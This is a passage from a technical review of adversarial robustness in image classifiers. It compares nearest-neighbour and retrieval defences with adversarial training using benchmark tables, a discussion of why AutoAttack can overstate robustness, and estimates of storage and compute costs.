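A defence's robust accuracy depends heavily on the images and the attack budget used to test it. Networks with the same add-on, MeanSparse, lead four rankings on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, but their scores differ by more than 40 points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists their robust accuracies as 87.28% on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5, 75.28% on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255.

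Published tests of nearest-neighbour defences cover handwritten digits, photographs, point clouds and film reviews, and they make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Image quilting's accuracy under attack ranged from about 65% to 0%, depending on how much the attacker knew.

### A shared test on ImageNet

Dubey and colleagues compared their web-scale search with other defences on ImageNet, using ten-step PGD attacks at a normalised l2 distance of 0.06. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

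| Defence | Clean | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Crop ensemble | 65.2 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Total variation minimisation | 63.5 | 33.8 | 59.7 |
| Image quilting | 41.4 | 37.9 | 61.8 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 55.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| Retrieval-augmented network | 60.9 | 25.9 | – |
| Web-scale search, 1 billion selected images | 68.1 | 46.2 | 58.7 |
| Web-scale search, 100 million Flickr images | 61.3 | 30.9 | 39.5 |
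| Same search, 1.3 million ImageNet images | 47.1 | 28.6 | 31.2 |

A crop ensemble classifies many crops of the image and averages the predictions. Total variation minimisation keeps a random sample of the pixels and rebuilds a smooth picture from them. Adversarial logit pairing is adversarial training with an extra penalty for giving the clean and attacked versions of an image different outputs.

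The billion-image search has the best clean and grey-box scores, but the crop ensemble comes within 0.6 points of it in the grey-box test without storing any images. The search's lead depends on a database that few other groups could build. When the search uses 100 million public Flickr photographs instead, it scores below all three methods that transform the image.

Zhao and Cho's retrieval-augmented network is at a disadvantage because it used ResNet-18, while the other results are for the larger ResNet-50. The network scored 69.5% on clean images without the defence, and the defence lowered that by about 9 points, close to the 8-point drop from the billion-image search. Zhao and Cho also stored only the ImageNet training set. With those same images, the method of Dubey and colleagues is 3 points better than theirs under attack and 14 points worse on clean images. The size of the database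 probably explains most of the gap between the two methods, and Zhao and Cho's network seems to make better use of a small one.

The attack did not account for the defences, which favours every method that adds a step the attacker doesn't know about and puts adversarial logit pairing at a disadvantage. If the grey-box attack used the logit-pairing network's own gradients, as the definition implies, it left out no part of that defence. Logit pairing's 27.9% is then close to a white-box result, unlike the 46.2% for the web-scale search, because the attack left out the search step.

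### Scores before and after stronger attacks

The next table has one row for each main method. "Clean loss" is the drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, and the two attack columns give robust accuracy in per cent. A dash means there is no figure.

| Method | What it does | Test | Clean loss | Designers' attack | Strongest attack found | Who ran the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
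| Retrieval-augmented network | averages the features of similar images | ImageNet, l2 | 8.6 | 25.9 | – | – |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | lets neighbours vote at every layer | MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 0.1 | 80.4 | 0 | *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* |
| Web-scale search | classifies similar web images | ImageNet, l2 | 8.0 | 46.2 | – | its designers |
| Image quilting | rebuilds the image from stored patches | ImageNet, l2 | about 6 | 31 | 0 | Athalye and colleagues |
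| KNN-Defense | classifies similar objects | ModelNet40, 200 points removed | 4.5 | 74.6 | – | – |
| Vote with adversarial copies | adds attacked images to the store | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 13.8 | 50.5 | – | – |
| Soft kNN training with a vote | trains features to stay near their own class | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | – | 42.9 | 42.9 | its designers |
| CLIPure | moves CLIP features towards typical ones | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | – | 91.1 | – | – |
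| ReACT-CLIP | corrects CLIP features using noisy copies | 12 datasets, 8/255 | 1.1 | 59.9 | – | – |
| Mixup | trains on blends of images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | gains 1.0 | 71.5 | 3.1 | Pang and colleagues |
| Mixup inference | blends the input with stored images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.5 | 63.3 | – | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Dirichlet synonym hulls | trains on mixtures of synonyms | IMDB reviews | 1.6 | 80.5 | 27.0 | Li and colleagues |
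| NNPRAT | uses neighbours only in training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 11.8 | 54.8 | 49.1 | its designers |
| Adversarial training | trains on attacked images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10.2 | 51.3 | 47.6 | reported with NNPRAT |

Dubey and colleagues broke their own defence but published the result only as a curve. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented mixup inference. Its clean loss is relative to the same network without test-time mixing. The table's 71.5% for mixup is an FGSM score from Verma and colleagues. Li and colleagues tested the Dirichlet method with a different network and different synonyms from those in the original test. For NNPRAT and adversarial training, the clean loss is relative to the 93.02% that Bunzel gives for an ordinary ResNet-18, and the strongest attack is AutoAttack.

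Accuracy fell by 31 to 80 points in the four rows where a later group measured it under a stronger attack. Adversarial training and NNPRAT, which add nothing at test time, lost only 4 and 6 points when the attack changed from PGD to AutoAttack. Some of the highest scores in the table, including CLIPure's 91.1% and KNN-Defense's 74.6%, come from methods that nobody appears to have tested with an attack designed for them. Sitawarin and Wagner's measurements of mean perturbation norms on MNIST, which don't fit into a table of accuracies, also favoured adversarial training over the neighbour defences.

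### The present standard

The newest model Bunzel found on RobustBench in July 2026 was from 2024, so the leaders had not changed since that year. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | l-infinity budget | Leading network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.0 |

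*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) takes an adversarially trained network and adds a step that removes small variations of each feature around its average. This removes much of the adversarial perturbation, and the network keeps most of its accuracy because large variations pass through. The step raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, so adversarial training still provides nearly all the robustness. The step has no gradient close to the average, which could keep AutoAttack from finding some adversarial examples. The gains are small enough that a somewhat better attack might remove them.

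Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model exaggerates the loss of clean accuracy due to robustness, because the best ordinary model often has a different architecture. Bunzel therefore also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The billion-image search and the retrieval-augmented network lose about as much on ImageNet, so neighbour defences have no clear advantage in clean accuracy there.

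The billion-image search had a clean accuracy of 68.1%, above the 62.6% average for RobustBench's ImageNet models from 2019. By 2024, the average for new robust models had risen to 77.4%.

CLIPure's reported AutoAttack scores would put it well ahead of both leaders, but it corrects the features at test time, and AutoAttack is less reliable for such methods.

### Why AutoAttack is not enough for a neighbour search

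For ordinary networks, AutoAttack is hard to improve on. Xie and colleagues ran 17 attacks on ten leading CIFAR-10 models and counted an image as robust only if it withstood all of them. For nine models, robust accuracy was only 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. It was 0.99 points lower for the tenth, which they label "Mixing". That model's clean accuracy of 95.23% matches that of a model in Bunzel's list that combines a robust network with an ordinary one, which suggests that they are the same model.

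A neighbour search causes much larger errors in measured robustness. In the web-scale defence, the gradient is zero as long as the neighbours stay the same, so three of AutoAttack's four attacks have no gradient to follow. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. It can make some progress, but replacing one of 50 neighbours barely changes the average, and the new neighbour may well belong to the right class. AutoAttack could therefore report a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy for a defence that fails when an attack targets the search features.

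Zhao and Cho's network has gradients, but they are computed with the retrieved images held fixed. An attack that follows them searches for a weak point in the hull of the currently retrieved images and reaches a hull of wrong-class images only by chance. Quilting and mixup inference involve random choices, so a single evaluation may not show whether a step helped the attacker.

RobustBench's organisers restrict which models they accept, to keep out defences that only make gradient-based attacks fail. A neighbour defence's high AutoAttack score is therefore comparable with those on the leaderboard only if its designers also report an attack on the neighbour search. The measured robustness of a neighbour defence depends heavily on the attack used. The soft kNN attack lowered the accuracy of deep k-nearest neighbours by 13 to 26 points more than older attacks on the vote did, whereas the 17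 combined attacks lowered accuracy by at most one point more than AutoAttack did.

In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) dealt with a similar problem in a defence that doesn't use neighbours. They averaged the probabilities from a robust network and an ordinary one, after changing the ordinary network's output so that its top class gets 100%. This change removes the ordinary network's gradient, so they designed attacks that get around the missing gradient and used them alongside AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the combination's clean accuracy was 7.86 percentage points higher than that of the best single robust network, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower.

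### Memory and search time

Each image in the web-scale database takes up about 1 kilobyte for its 256 feature values and another 4 kilobytes for a full list of predicted probabilities over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table shows the total storage, and its last column shows the computation needed to compare an input with every stored image, relative to the roughly 4 billion multiplications ResNet-50 needs to classify one picture.

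| Stored images | Features | Full predictions | Exact search, in ResNet-50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million (ImageNet) | 1.3 GB | 5.1 GB | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 102 GB | 400 GB | 6.4 |
| 1 billion | 1 TB | 4 TB | 64 |
| 50 billion | 51 TB | 200 TB | 3,200 |

A store the size of ImageNet fits on an ordinary computer and adds little computation. At a billion images, the predictions take up more space than the features, but they are easy to compress because the diversity-based weights use only the 21 largest probabilities. Storing those with their class numbers takes about 126 bytes per image. Dubey and colleagues also compressed the features for their 50-billion-image database, so it was smaller than the table suggests.

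In practice, an approximate search avoids comparing the input with every image. Dubey and colleagues run one on graphics processors and say that such searches take milliseconds even with billions of images, but they don't report timings for their own system. Jamali and colleagues measured 5.4 milliseconds per object for KNN-Defense, but with fewer than 10,000 stored objects.

Deep k-nearest neighbours needs far more memory per image because it stores the output of every layer. Going by the uncompressed sizes that Dubey and colleagues list, four layers of ResNet-50 contain 1.5 million numbers per image, or 6 megabytes. The ImageNet training set would therefore take up 7.7 terabytes, almost 6,000 times as much as the compressed features of one layer. Hashing speeds up the search but does not by itself reduce this storage.

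As long as the feature network stays the same, the defender can add an image to the store with one pass through the network and a new index entry, whereas an adversarially trained network needs further training to learn from new data. Replacing the feature network takes much more computation, because the defender has to recompute the features of every stored image. At 1,000 images per second, this would take one processor 11.6 days for a billion images and about 19 months for 50 billion.

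### Training and testing

Adversarial training, by contrast, adds a lot of computation during training but none at test time. With ten-step PGD, each weight update requires ten additional forward and backward passes, so training takes about 11 times as much computation as usual. Bai and colleagues call training robust networks from scratch "highly expensive" and avoid it by combining existing networks, but their method has to run two networks for every input.

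By a rough estimate for ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 normally and building a database of a billion images takes about a third as much computation as ten-step adversarial training. A backward pass takes about twice as much work as a forward pass, so 90 epochs of ordinary training on the 1.28 million images are equivalent to 346 million forward passes. Ten-step adversarial training is equivalent to 3.8 billion. Computing the features and predictions for the database takes one billion. But a defender who uses the database also has to collect the images, keep several terabytes available and run a search for every input.

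Adversarial training can take much less compute if it uses one-step attacks. Singh and colleagues cite a variant that finishes within one GPU-hour. Their own method, NNPRAT, uses a multi-step attack, and they describe its additional computation as negligible. This is plausible, since comparing all the output vectors in a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images takes about 160,000 multiplications, while ResNet-18 needs hundreds of millions for each image.

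Testing a defence with AutoAttack also takes 4,900 steps per image, according to Xie and colleagues. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that is up to 49 million steps, equivalent to as many as 980 passes through the training set. Their own single attack takes about 3% of the time and gives similar results on ordinary robust networks. Testing a neighbour defence also requires repeating the neighbour search as the attack changes the image. Updating the neighbours every 20 steps, as Sitawarin and Wagner did on plain kNN, would require 245 searches per image in a 4,900-step attack.
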